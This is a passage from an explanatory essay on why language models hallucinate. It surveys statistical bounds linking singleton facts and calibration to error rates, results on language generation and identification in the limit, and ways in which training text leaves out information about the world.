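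The estimate requires independent draws, and web text isn't drawn independently. If a second website copied every sentence in the table, the collection would have no singletons and the estimate would fall to zero, even though the copies contain nothing new. Developers try to remove duplicates from training text, which reduces this problem. But if they also remove genuine repetitions, the estimate will be too high.

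More data will reduce the missing mass, but perhaps slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once, even as the dataset grows. The missing mass can still shrink, because the estimate divides the number of these entities by the number of draws. For example, if the number of distinct entities grows with the square root of the number of draws, a hundred times as much data will cut the missing mass to a tenth.

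### Why a good predictor produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala show that missing mass leads to errors if a model is also *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match the actual frequencies. Missing mass alone doesn't make a model produce falsehoods, since the model could repeat only what it has seen.

Kalai and Vempala give the example of an online post saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its glowing reviews. A model that predicts text well must give some probability to sentences like this, because people write them. But if the model generates one, it will almost certainly be false, because the training text rarely shows what a particular person had for lunch. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of such posts occur exactly once in the training text. If so, a calibrated model would be wrong in about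 half of the posts of this kind that it generated.

They prove that, with probability of at least 99 per cent over the choice of training set,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The *monofact rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents, n. The setting is easier for a model than reality in several ways, because the documents are independent, contain no errors and state at most one fact each, and the model generates text without a prompt.

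The proof assumes that all unobserved statements of a given kind are, on average, equally probable. This resembles the equal weighting in Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, but here it applies only to arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to make mistakes in arithmetic. They also see none for models to invent references to books and articles, which tend to appear in many places. If a model does invent them, the cause may be its limited capacity or something else about its design or training.

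Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use this kind of assumption to derive a lower bound on false statements without assuming calibration. They say that a model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. Suppose that at most one in a million unseen statements is true, and that the training data give no reason to think any one of them more likely to be true than another. Then, with 99 per cent confidence, at least 99.99 per cent of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. A model can avoid false statements altogether only by repeating its training data.

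The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is close to its premise. If nearly all unseen statements are false and nothing distinguishes the true ones, then a model that generates an unseen statement will nearly always be wrong. A model that works out unfamiliar sums also generates unseen statements, but it avoids this high error rate because the premise doesn't hold for sums.

### Generating and recognising valid text

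In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the earlier result to errors of every kind. They did this by comparing two tasks: generating valid text and recognising it. Divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now make up a test in which half of the items are valid strings from the training distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The task, which they call *Is-It-Valid*, is to say which are which. Any language model can take this test if we count it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

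error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on Is-It-Valid) − |V|/|E| − calibration gap

The argument runs as follows. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|.

- The model makes two kinds of mistake on the test: it rejects valid strings that are outside A, and it accepts errors that are inside A. Each half of the test counts equally, so twice the error rate on the test is the share of valid text outside A plus the share of errors inside A.
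- Every error inside A has a probability above 1/|E| under the model. The model therefore generates errors from A with a probability at least as large as the share of errors inside A.
- If the model is calibrated, it generates strings outside A exactly as often as they occur in real text. At most |V| of these strings are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Except for a probability of at most |V|/|E|, everything the model generates from outside A is therefore an error.

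Adding the last two amounts gives the inequality. When valid and invalid strings are hard to tell apart, a calibrated model will generate many invalid ones. The argument doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so it applies to any method of fitting a distribution to text.

The *calibration gap* is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to A and the share of real text that lies in A. Training tends to close this gap if the model can make the necessary adjustment, because doing so lowers the average loss. Suppose that strings in A make up 70 per cent of real text but the model gives them a total probability of 60 per cent. Scaling their total probability up to 70 per cent, and that of all other strings down to 30 per cent, would lower the average loss by about 0.03 bits per text. Closing the gap requires much less than matching the whole distribution.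 Even a model that gives every string the same probability has no calibration gap.

Kalai and colleagues support this with OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after the first stage of training, and post-training made it less so. This is only indirect evidence, because calibration on a multiple-choice test is different from calibration over everything a model might write.

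### The bound for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give limits in both directions. They suppose that each prompt has a single correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other prompts, and that "I don't know" is never an error. The *singleton rate* is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. For birthdays, each prompt has 364 wrong answers. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, every learning algorithm then produces a model with

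error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

There is also an efficient algorithm that produces a perfectly calibrated model with, again with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≤ singleton rate − (singleton rate)/365 + 13/√N

The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 0.20.

| Training examples (N) | Lower limit for any model, before subtracting its calibration gap | Upper limit for the calibrated algorithm |
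|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | −71% (uninformative) | 33% |
| 10⁶ | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10⁸ | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10¹⁰ | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a hundred million examples, subtracting 0.0055 for the number of wrong answers and 0.0146 for sample size gives a lower limit on the error rate of about 18 per cent. With ten thousand examples, the correction for sample size is 0.90, so the lower limit is below zero and rules out no error rate. The correction allows for chance differences between the sample and its source, and it is large because the theorem has to hold for every algorithm and every distribution of prompts. The lower limit therefore doesn't show that models trained on small samples make fewer errors. At the same singleton rate, it rises above zero at about 330,000 examples.

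Apart from a small correction for sample size, the upper limit is 364/365 of the singleton rate. This is the expected error rate of a model that recalls every birthday in its training data and picks a random date for everyone else. The upper limit therefore shows that a calibrated model doesn't have to make mistakes about facts it has seen. In this example, the sample is enough to answer about four-fifths of the questions correctly, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

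However, the theorem assumes that each person comes up as often in users' questions as in the training data. Users who ask more often about obscure people will get more wrong answers. The rate of 0.20 is also only an illustration. Das and Srivastava point out that the training data of commercial models are rarely available, so outsiders usually can't measure the real rate.

### Answering "I don't know"

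Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and their formula shows how a model can avoid them. A model makes no errors if it gives the correct birthday for everyone in its training data and otherwise answers "I don't know". This might seem to contradict a lower limit of 18 per cent on the error rate.

The calibration gap explains this. Suppose the people who wrote the training text always gave a date. The model puts all its probability on one response to each question, so all its responses are in the set A, and it gives A a total probability of 1. But only about 80 per cent of real text is in A, because the other 20 per cent states birthdays the model hasn't learned. The calibration gap is therefore about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate, and the model avoids errors by no longer imitating how people write.

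Post-training can move a model toward admitting uncertainty, although most popular tests discourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know". Theorists studying formal languages have found a related conflict between avoiding errors and covering a whole language.

Abstaining also takes memory, because the model has to distinguish facts it has seen from similar statements it hasn't. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory will tend to accept many false statements as facts. A standard result in computer science is that a system that recognises every stored fact, and wrongly accepts a fraction f of other statements, needs about log₂(1/f) bits per fact. For f = 1/1,000, that is about 10 bits. Suppose such a system is tested on all 365 possible birthdays of an unfamiliar person. If each date independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of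 acceptance, there is about a 31 per cent chance that the system will accept at least one. With 17 bits per fact, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models small enough for them to control the training data completely. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent by changing how often records were likely to repeat. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

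The theory's lower limit on the hallucination rate subtracts miscalibration, which increased along with the singleton rate, so the theory does not predict a rise to 100 per cent. The singleton rate alone therefore did not predict how often these models would hallucinate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between models and datasets, so they tested only its general direction.

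They then fine-tuned four older transformers (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2), training the existing models further on invented biographies. Datasets with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. When they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training, the smallest T5's hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent.

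This result fits the theory's prediction for a less calibrated model, but it doesn't show that the model knew more. Its accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same. Miao and Kearns think the model just generated familiar facts more often, and they warn that models may become prone to mention whatever developers repeat. The best time to repeat examples also differed between models. Repeating them near the end of training made GPT-2 hallucinate more, while repeating them at the start reduced its hallucinations by 8 to 10 per cent.

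Das and Srivastava ran a similar test in 2026 with n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model generated text absent from its training data, the more often human and AI judges decided that its output could not be a review. But n-gram models often produce garbled text when they depart from their training data, so this is weak evidence about better models. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

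*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* tests more recent models. In its main experiment, a model receives chemical elements and some target properties and must name the exact material. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on datasets in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the examples had a combination of elements that appeared only once. They then tested it on other materials from the same version of the source database. As the share of such examples rose, the model named more false materials, as Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts, but it also named more real materials that were absent from its training data.

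Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for correct new statements. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity* therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling whether they are true. A model that generates frontier statements will average one discovery per hallucination if each statement has a 0.5 chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 0.9. Chemistry falls between birthdays and sums because the sample makes some answers much more likely than others without determining which is correct.

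To check whether the result was due to the greater variety of datasets with many singletons, the researchers held the number of element combinations at 5,000 in datasets of 10,000 examples. The number of discoveries still rose with the share of singletons. When they trained for three or five passes over the data instead of one, miscalibration grew with the share of singletons and the number of discoveries stopped rising.

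These experiments don't test the original theorem exactly. A singleton here is a combination of elements, which may cover several materials, rather than an individual fact. The researchers also chose examples to reach a particular share of singletons instead of drawing them at random, so that share is not a Good–Turing estimate of what the database contains beyond the training set. Miao and Kearns drew their training data at random from populations they had constructed, which fits the theorem better, but their models were much weaker. Both groups controlled only the data they added themselves. Neither measured the singleton rate in a large model's original training text, which one would need to calculate the bound for a commercial product.

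## Producing valid text without identifying the language

A model can avoid errors without knowing every valid string, because it only has to produce valid ones. Computer scientists have studied how much easier this is than identifying the whole *language*, which they define as an infinite set of strings. A string is valid if it belongs to the set, and the basic version of the problem does not involve probabilities.

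### Two tasks in one game

An imaginary opponent, the *adversary*, picks a target language from a collection of candidates that the learner knows in advance. It then lists the target's strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually list every one. The learner sees only these valid strings. It never sees an example of an invalid string, and nobody tells it whether its answers are right. After each string it has to respond, and there are two versions of what it must do:

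- In *identification in the limit*, the learner names a language from the collection. It succeeds if, after finitely many steps, it always names the target.
- In *generation in the limit*, the learner outputs a string that the adversary has not listed. It succeeds if, after finitely many steps, every output belongs to the target.

In both versions the learner can make any finite number of mistakes, and it doesn't have to detect when it has made its last one.

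Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit in 1967 and proved that it is impossible even for some simple collections of languages. An example with integers in place of strings shows why. For each i ≥ 0, let Lᵢ be the set of integers from −i upward, so L₀ starts at 0 and L₁ starts at −1. The collection contains every Lᵢ and Z, the set of all integers.

Suppose a learner could identify every language in this collection. The adversary starts by listing 0, 1, 2 and so on. The target might be L₀, so the learner must guess L₀ at some point. The adversary then lists −1 and continues upward by at least one number until the learner guesses L₁, as it eventually must for the same reason. Then the adversary lists −2, and so on. If this goes on forever, the adversary lists every integer, so the target is Z. But the learner has guessed some Lᵢ instead of Z infinitely often, so it has not identified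 the target.

Without Z, identification would be easy. The learner could guess the Lᵢ that starts at the smallest negative integer listed so far, or L₀ if there is none. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections allow identification. Leaving aside computability, her condition is that every language L in the collection must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings from L such that any smaller language in the collection that lies inside L is missing at least one of them. The set {−3} is a tell-tale for L₃. Z has no tell-tale, because every finite set of integers is contained in some Lᵢ, and every Lᵢ lies inside Z. Identification is hard in such cases because valid examples never contradict a guess that is too large.

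Generation is easy for the same collection, with Z included. A learner that always outputs one more than the largest number listed so far is right at every step, whichever language is the target. It succeeds even though the data never determine whether the target is Z.

Random sampling does not make identification possible either. Suppose the target is Z, the examples are i.i.d., and the integers below −1,000 have a total probability of one in a million. A sample of 10,000 then has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of them. A learner could estimate the distribution very accurately from this sample and still not know whether −1,001 is valid. Building on a 1988 result of Angluin's, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves more generally that if a collection does not allow identification against an adversary, no learner can make its probability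 of a wrong guess fall to zero for every possible source of i.i.d. examples.

### Why generation is always possible

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a single algorithm can generate in the limit from every *countable* collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a finite or infinite list. Even the collection of all languages that a computer program can recognise is countable, because one can list all programs in order of length.

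A learner that generates from the first listed language consistent with the examples fails if Z comes first. No example ever contradicts Z, so the learner might output negative numbers forever when the target is L₀.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this with what they call *critical* languages. A language is critical at some step if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. At step t, the learner looks at the first t languages on the list, finds the last critical one and outputs an unseen string from it. The proof that this works has three parts:

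1. Only finitely many languages come before the target on the list. If one of them does not contain the whole target, it lacks some string of the target. The adversary must eventually list that string, which rules the language out. From then on, the target lies inside every earlier language that still fits, so it is critical and stays critical.
2. If two languages are critical, the later one lies inside the earlier one, by definition.
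3. Once the learner has reached the target's place on the list and the target is critical, the last critical language is either the target or a language inside it. Either way, the output is valid.

Suppose the list is Z, L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, the target is Z, and the smallest number so far is −3. Then L₀, L₁ and L₂ no longer fit. Z and L₃ are critical, but L₄ is not, because it isn't inside L₃. A learner that has gone far enough down the list therefore generates from L₃, and although this is the wrong language, all its outputs are valid because L₃ is inside Z.

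For a finite collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that a fixed number of examples is enough. Among groups of candidates that share only finitely many strings, let m be the largest number that any group shares. After m + 1 different examples, the candidates that still fit share more than m strings, so they must share infinitely many. The learner can output any of these shared strings without knowing which candidate is the target. Identification has no such fixed number, even with two candidates. If one candidate contains all strings and the other only those of even length, the adversary can start with as many even-length strings as it likes.

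Infinite collections of languages may offer no such safe set of common strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of languages that consist of an endless sequence of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 8, 11, 14 and so on, plus any finite set of extra numbers. Every number in the sample could be an extra, so the examples never guarantee that any particular unseen number is valid. A learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers so far and adding their difference to the larger one. Once the adversary has listed all the extras and two larger numbers from the sequence, every number the learner produces is valid.

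This example is relevant to the complaint that models generalise without evidence, because from some point on every output is valid, even though the data never prove that the next one will be. The learner cannot tell when it has reached that point. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, with i.i.d. examples, the probability of failure can fall exponentially, to at most Ce^(−cn) after n examples. But C and c depend on the unknown source, so a developer cannot use the formula to work out how many examples are enough.

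### How much of the language a valid generator covers

A learner can be right at every step and still produce very little of the language. In the integer example, it could always output the next power of ten above everything listed so far. Each output is valid in every candidate language, but only seven of the 2,000,001 integers from −1,000,000 to 1,000,000 are powers of ten, and the share shrinks towards zero as the range grows.

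Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm can have the same problem. It can never determine whether its current language is small enough to be safe, so it keeps moving to smaller ones. They compared this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and left open whether a valid generator must give up breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for any collection that doesn't allow identification, no generator that works one token at a time can achieve both validity and breadth, if breadth means being able to produce every unseen string of the target. To see why in the integer example, suppose a generator did achieve both. After enough examples, the strings it could output, together with those already listed, would be exactly the target. A learner could then identify the target by checking whether this set contained −1, −2, −3 and so on,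 going one number further at each step. It would guess Z until it found a gap, and then the Lᵢ that stops at the gap. But the adversary's strategy above shows that no learner can identify every language in this collection.

Their proof requires a way to check whether the generator could output a given string, and they show that this check is always possible for token-by-token generators. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later found a collection for which no generator of any kind can have both properties. Letting the generator omit a finite number of valid strings doesn't help either, at least for token-by-token generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

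These results are strong, but they concern which strings a generator could output, however rarely. A language model's last step usually gives every token a probability above zero, so unless developers cut off the improbable tokens, the model can in principle output any string. By these definitions, it has complete breadth but is invalid, even if it would produce an invalid string only once in a trillion attempts.

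The conflict disappears if the learner also sees invalid strings, labelled as such. In the integer example, it can guess Z until it sees a negative integer labelled invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training on human feedback. Their theorem assumes that the learner eventually sees a correct label for every string, though, whereas human raters judge a small number of outputs and sometimes make mistakes. (Programs that try to detect hallucinations from valid text alone face much the same obstacle as identification.)

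### Density

In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) require less than complete breadth. With the target language's strings in a fixed order, they measure the share of the first N strings that the learner ever outputs. The *lower density* is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as N grows. They found an algorithm that, for every countable collection of languages, generates validly in the limit and achieves a lower density of at least 1/8.

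Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raised this to 1/2, which is the best possible. The limit arises because the learner gets no credit for strings that the adversary has already listed. An adversary that lists the target in order will therefore get to about half of the strings first, even if the learner knows exactly which language it is. A learner that output nine strings per turn instead of one might reach 90 per cent, so the limit does not mean that a valid model must miss half of the language.

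This doesn't contradict the result of Kalavasis and colleagues, who require the generator to have the whole language within its range at one time, while density counts everything the learner outputs over infinite time. For some collections, any learner that bases its outputs on a candidate language must keep returning to candidates that cover almost none of the target, even though it can use ones that cover nearly all of it at other times.

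A model with high overall density might still cover almost nothing on one topic. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language. By this stricter measure, the best share a learner can guarantee ranges from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection. If a string's position has two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, the learner that does best for one target may have to do worse for another. The designer must then decide which targets matter most, because the examples don't determine this.

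### When the examples leave something out

The results so far assume that the adversary eventually lists the whole target. Training data have no such guarantee, and critics argue that the data always omit something relevant (premise 5). Kleinberg and Wei study *partial enumeration*, in which the adversary may list any infinite part of the target and withhold the rest forever. They prove that a learner can still generate validly in the limit from every countable collection. If the listed part has lower density α in the target, the learner's output can achieve lower density α/2.

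They give an example in which each candidate language contains every positive whole number except one. If the missing number is odd and the adversary lists only even numbers, a learner cannot determine which number is missing, even from infinite data. It can still generate valid numbers by outputting an unseen number larger than t at each step t, since every output will be valid once t reaches the missing number. But it can only guess whether 5 is valid.

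*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies learners that may make errors forever, provided that the share of errors among their outputs falls to zero. It also considers learners that may use a fixed share of their outputs, however small, to repeat strings they have already seen. The table gives the lower density that an algorithm can guarantee in each case.

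| What the learner may do | Adversary lists the whole target | Adversary lists 10% of the target |
|---|---|---|
| New strings only, finitely many errors | 50% | 5% |
| New strings only, endless errors whose share falls to zero | 50% | 90% |
| Some repeats, finitely many errors | 100% | 10% |
| Some repeats, endless errors whose share falls to zero | 100% | 100% |

A crude strategy is enough to achieve the rise from 5 to 90 per cent. The learner lists all possible strings, valid or not, in some order. At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it outputs the first string on the list that has not yet come up, and at all other steps it makes a safe choice. These guesses become ever rarer, with only 20 in the first million steps, so the share of errors falls to zero. The learner still eventually outputs every string that the adversary withholds, which is 90 per cent of the target. But the thousandth guess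 comes after more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, so coverage "in the limit" can be complete and still have no practical value.

### Collections that force endless errors

A learner can be forced to make errors forever only if the collection of languages is uncountable, meaning too large to list. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied such collections in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*.

In one of them, strings are placed at the points of an endless tree, where every point leads to two others, and each language consists of all the strings along one path. The first point on a path holds one string, the second two, the third three and so on. Once the adversary lists one string at a point, the learner knows that the others there are valid too. But when the adversary lists the last string at a point, the learner has to guess what comes next, and the adversary can take the branch that makes the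 guess wrong. The adversary can do this once at each point, so errors never stop, but they become rarer. After 1,000 points the adversary has listed 500,500 strings, and the learner can have kept its errors to 1,000, or 0.2 per cent.

Panigrahi and colleagues then vary the construction so that the adversary can freely choose some of the strings at each point. With this change, for every error rate above zero and up to 100 per cent, some collection allows a learner to achieve that rate but no lower one. Tolerating more errors doesn't always give more breadth. For one collection, a learner can generate with finitely many errors, but its lower density cannot be guaranteed to exceed zero, however many errors it is allowed.

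The most extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers. The adversary lists 1, then always lists a number larger than any that it or the learner has named, so every number the learner outputs is missing from the target and therefore wrong. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the examples carry no information about other cases because the collection excludes almost nothing.

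An endless register of birthdays in which each person can have any date has the same property. The adversary can list people in order, giving each a date the learner hasn't guessed, and move someone up the list if the learner is close to guessing every date for them. If the dates were random instead, about one guess in 365 would be right. The singleton-rate bound covers that case. The theorem about countable collections doesn't help with arbitrary facts, because its assumption about the target rules out most ways of filling in such a register.

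### Can a model learn the word "every"?

In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) claim that language models cannot learn the meaning of "every", because it applies to collections of any size and training texts have a limited length. In their setting, a text lists objects one by one and states whether each is blue. The model must judge whether a text of any length is consistent with "every object is blue". They extend the claim to "always", "never" and logical consequence, and conclude that models will always lack formal guarantees on tasks that depend on these concepts.

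Asher and colleagues offer two proofs, each with its own assumption. The first relies on longer texts having lower probabilities, because a model multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. They count "every" as learned only if the model gives all consistent texts a probability above some fixed threshold, and long enough texts always fall below it. This seems to be the wrong test, because a text can have a low probability just by being long. If each statement has a probability of one half, a list of 20 has a probability below one in a million, even if there is no doubt that all the objects are blue. A simple program can correctly check a list of any length by reading through it and answering "no" at the first object that isn't blue.

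The second proof assumes that the model initially gives all hypotheses equal weight, so that texts up to a given length provide no evidence about longer ones. This assumption resembles the equal weighting in Wolpert's theorem and is open to the same objection. Asher and colleagues regard their assumptions as mild but acknowledge that they do not know whether their claims hold under different ones.

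The experiments by Asher and colleagues add little, because real failures of early models cannot show that no language model could learn the rule. They tested BERT-large, from 2018, on ten descriptions of two objects. It was right about the five in which the objects had the same colour and wrong about the five in which they didn't, as it would have been if it had always answered "yes". RoBERTa-large, from 2019, correctly rejected only 4 of 53 false cases, and none with five or more objects. In January 2023 ChatGPT said that everything on a shirt was blue, although the description gave no colour for the hearts on it. Asher and colleagues call their ChatGPT results anecdotal.

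### How far the results apply to language models

One way the game differs from real training is that an adversary chooses the order of the examples. This makes the positive results stronger, because a learner that can cope with the worst order can cope with any other. It also makes the negative results less worrying, because people who write web pages are not trying to mislead a learning algorithm. However, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that validity conflicts with complete breadth even when the examples are i.i.d.

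The positive results are limited because they assume infinite time. Developers stop training after trillions of tokens, and a guarantee that errors will eventually end does not mean they have ended by then. Many of the algorithms also need a list of candidate languages, which nobody has for English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan present their theorem as an explanation of why generation is possible at all, and accept that practical methods should exploit statistical regularities in text.

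The game also assumes that every string is either valid or invalid, and that every example is valid. Real training text contains falsehoods. The truth of a sentence can depend on when someone says it and to whom, and an answer can be partly right.

The most important difference for judging whether to trust a model may be that the learner in the basic game chooses what to say, while a person who asks a model a question has already chosen the subject. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, but only those with arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate language. An opening line for a story may come close to meeting this condition, but a request for a person's date of birth does not, because it has only one correct answer. In the integer example, a learner that never makes a mistake when it chooses its own numbers may still be unable to determine whether −50 is valid.

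## What training data leave out about the world

The critics' fifth premise is that training data omit relevant information. Whether an omission matters depends on what one wants to know.

### When data are enough for a question

Data are *sufficient* for a question if any two possible worlds with different answers would have produced different data. An accurate register of every birth in a town is sufficient for counting the births in March, but not for counting how many of the babies became left-handed, because a town with many left-handers and a town with few could have the same register.

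No dataset is sufficient to answer every question. One can always describe two worlds that differ only in something that left no trace in the data, such as what a particular person dreamed last night. Premise 5 is therefore trivially true if "relevant" means relevant to some question. It is a more substantive claim when applied to the questions people actually ask.

The definition also depends on which worlds count as possible. The register is sufficient only if we exclude worlds in which the clerk made mistakes. If we excluded nothing, we would face Goodman's problem again, and no data would be sufficient for any question about unobserved cases.

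With random data, we often can't be certain of an answer, since even a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row. Statisticians therefore use a weaker test and ask whether two worlds with different answers would produce the same *distribution* of data. If they would, we can't tell them apart with a sample of any size.

Training data can contain enough information to determine an answer that nobody has written down. Suppose one article reports that a woman turned 40 on the day of the first Moon landing, and an encyclopedia dates the landing to 20 July 1969. Together they imply that she was born on 20 July 1929, although a count of explicit birthday statements would miss it. Experiments have to test whether models combine such hints.

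### Text and the circumstances behind it

A nurse who writes "the patient's blood group is" looks at a test result to finish the sentence. If 45 per cent of such sentences in the source end with "O", a model that has only the preceding words can do no better than give "O" a probability of 0.45, even though the nurse knows the right word.

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, writes the distribution of text alone, or *text-only distribution*, as an average over the circumstances (z) behind the text:

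p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, z) × p(z | text so far)

where the sum runs over all possible circumstances. More data and better training can bring a model's p̂ closer to the left side, but they do not recover z. The text so far is sufficient for predicting the next token if knowing z as well would not change the probabilities. That is roughly true of "7 × 8 =" and clearly false of the blood group.

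Cao and Vempala (2025) show in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that training can make a model's output hard to distinguish from the training text over long stretches. This gives reason to think that training can get close to the text-only distribution. But the result compares the output only with other text, not with the world it describes, so a model could still write an authentic-looking hospital record that states the wrong blood group for the patient.

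Corielli works out the consequences for a source that produces 0s and 1s and is always in one of two hidden states. In one state the symbols alternate, and in the other each symbol is a fair coin toss. The source usually stays in its current state but sometimes switches. Suppose the coin tosses have happened to alternate for a while, so an ideal predictor gives the alternating state a probability of 0.9. It then assigns a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95 to the next symbol alternating, when the true probability is 0.5. The entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.29 bits for the predictor's forecast but 1 bit for the true distribution. Corielli calls the difference a *sufficiency gap*.

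Making the predictor less confident in every prediction reduces one error but increases another. Developers can make a model's probabilities more even by raising a setting called *temperature*. A temperature of 2 would reduce the 0.95 to about 0.81, which is closer to the truth if the source is tossing coins. But if the source is in the alternating state, the chance of generating a wrong symbol rises from 5 to 19 per cent.

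Corielli calls the predictor's confidence "false authority", which is a little unfair. Of all the texts with this history, 90 per cent come from the alternating state, and the next symbol alternates 95 per cent of the time. The predictor is therefore calibrated on average, but it is overconfident in a tenth of cases and slightly underconfident in the others, and the history does not show which case applies. How much this matters in practice depends on how often users' circumstances differ from those in which people usually write such text.

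### Stationary, representative and ergodic sources

The text-only distribution is a fixed target only if the source is *stationary*, meaning that the probability of a string does not depend on when it appears. Text is not stationary because both language and the world change. In articles from 2008, "the tallest building in the world is" continues with "Taipei 101", and in articles from 2012 it continues with "the Burj Khalifa". Pooling the articles gives a mixture of the two answers that was not correct in either year, unless the text includes dates that a model can use.

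A sample is *representative* if it contains each kind of case in the same proportion as the population being studied. Suppose that one diner in ten has a bad meal, and that diners who have bad meals are five times as likely as others to post a review. Then about 36 per cent of reviews will describe a bad meal. A million more reviews would not bring this figure any closer to 10 per cent. Correcting it requires knowing how likely each kind of diner is to post, which the reviews don't record.

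*Ergodicity* concerns whether one long text can reveal the same frequencies as many texts. In *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, Dębowski (2017) calls a stationary source ergodic if the frequency of every string in any endless text it produces approaches that string's probability. He imagines picking a random book from a library. "Bijection" will be common in a mathematics book and "fossil" in a book on palaeontology. However long the mathematics book is, the frequency of "fossil" in it will not approach the average for the library, so estimating that average requires reading other books.

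A token count can exaggerate how much a training set contains. For example, a billion words from a single website may be a very small sample of topics. In the simple sources that Yüksel and Flammarion studied, the additional error outside the sample is related to how quickly the source *mixes*, meaning how quickly its earlier state stops affecting what it produces.

A stationary source that is not ergodic behaves as though someone chose a topic at random and then wrote about it forever. Dębowski studies sources whose topic takes infinitely many independent facts to describe. In his simplest example, the topic is a numbered list of yes-or-no facts, each settled in advance by a coin toss. Each statement in the text reports one fact chosen at random from the list, with low-numbered facts chosen more often. If the probability of choosing fact k is proportional to 1/k^α, with α greater than 1,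 then the number of facts a reader can learn from n statements before reaching the first gap in the list grows roughly as n^(1/α). For α = 2, a hundred times as much text gives only about ten times as many facts. Every statement is true and every fact eventually appears, but any finite text leaves out infinitely many facts.

Dębowski suspects that natural language is similar. He proves that the number of independent facts one can infer from a text must be roughly smaller than the number of distinct word-like strings that a certain compression program detects in it. In a sample of Shakespeare's plays, the number of these strings grows approximately as a power of the text's length. This fits his suspicion but is weak evidence for it, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of facts, and the true number could be far lower.

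### Events, skills and results that never reach the text

Developers collect training text up to some *cut-off* date. That text would be the same whoever won an election a month later, so it isn't sufficient to determine who won, although it may support a forecast. Some other later events can be determined from earlier text. For example, astronomy books written before the cut-off are sufficient to determine the date of the next solar eclipse, if the laws of motion continue to hold.

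Other facts predate the cut-off but nobody wrote them down. In a short blog post, *The LLM Training Corpus is a Small Subset of All Knowledge*, Skycak claims that most knowledge has never appeared in public writing and that people acquire it by solving practical problems. He gives no figures, and the proportion would be hard to measure. For example, a technician may know that one machine in a factory jams in humid weather but never have had a reason to record it, and the manual would read the same if the machine didn't jam.

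Writers also report some results and not others. Suppose 20 research groups each test a useless drug, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting a positive result by luck. On average, one will. If only that group publishes, the literature will contain a single favourable trial, just as it might if the drug worked and only one group had tested it. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the published text alone, but they easily could with a public register of every trial begun.

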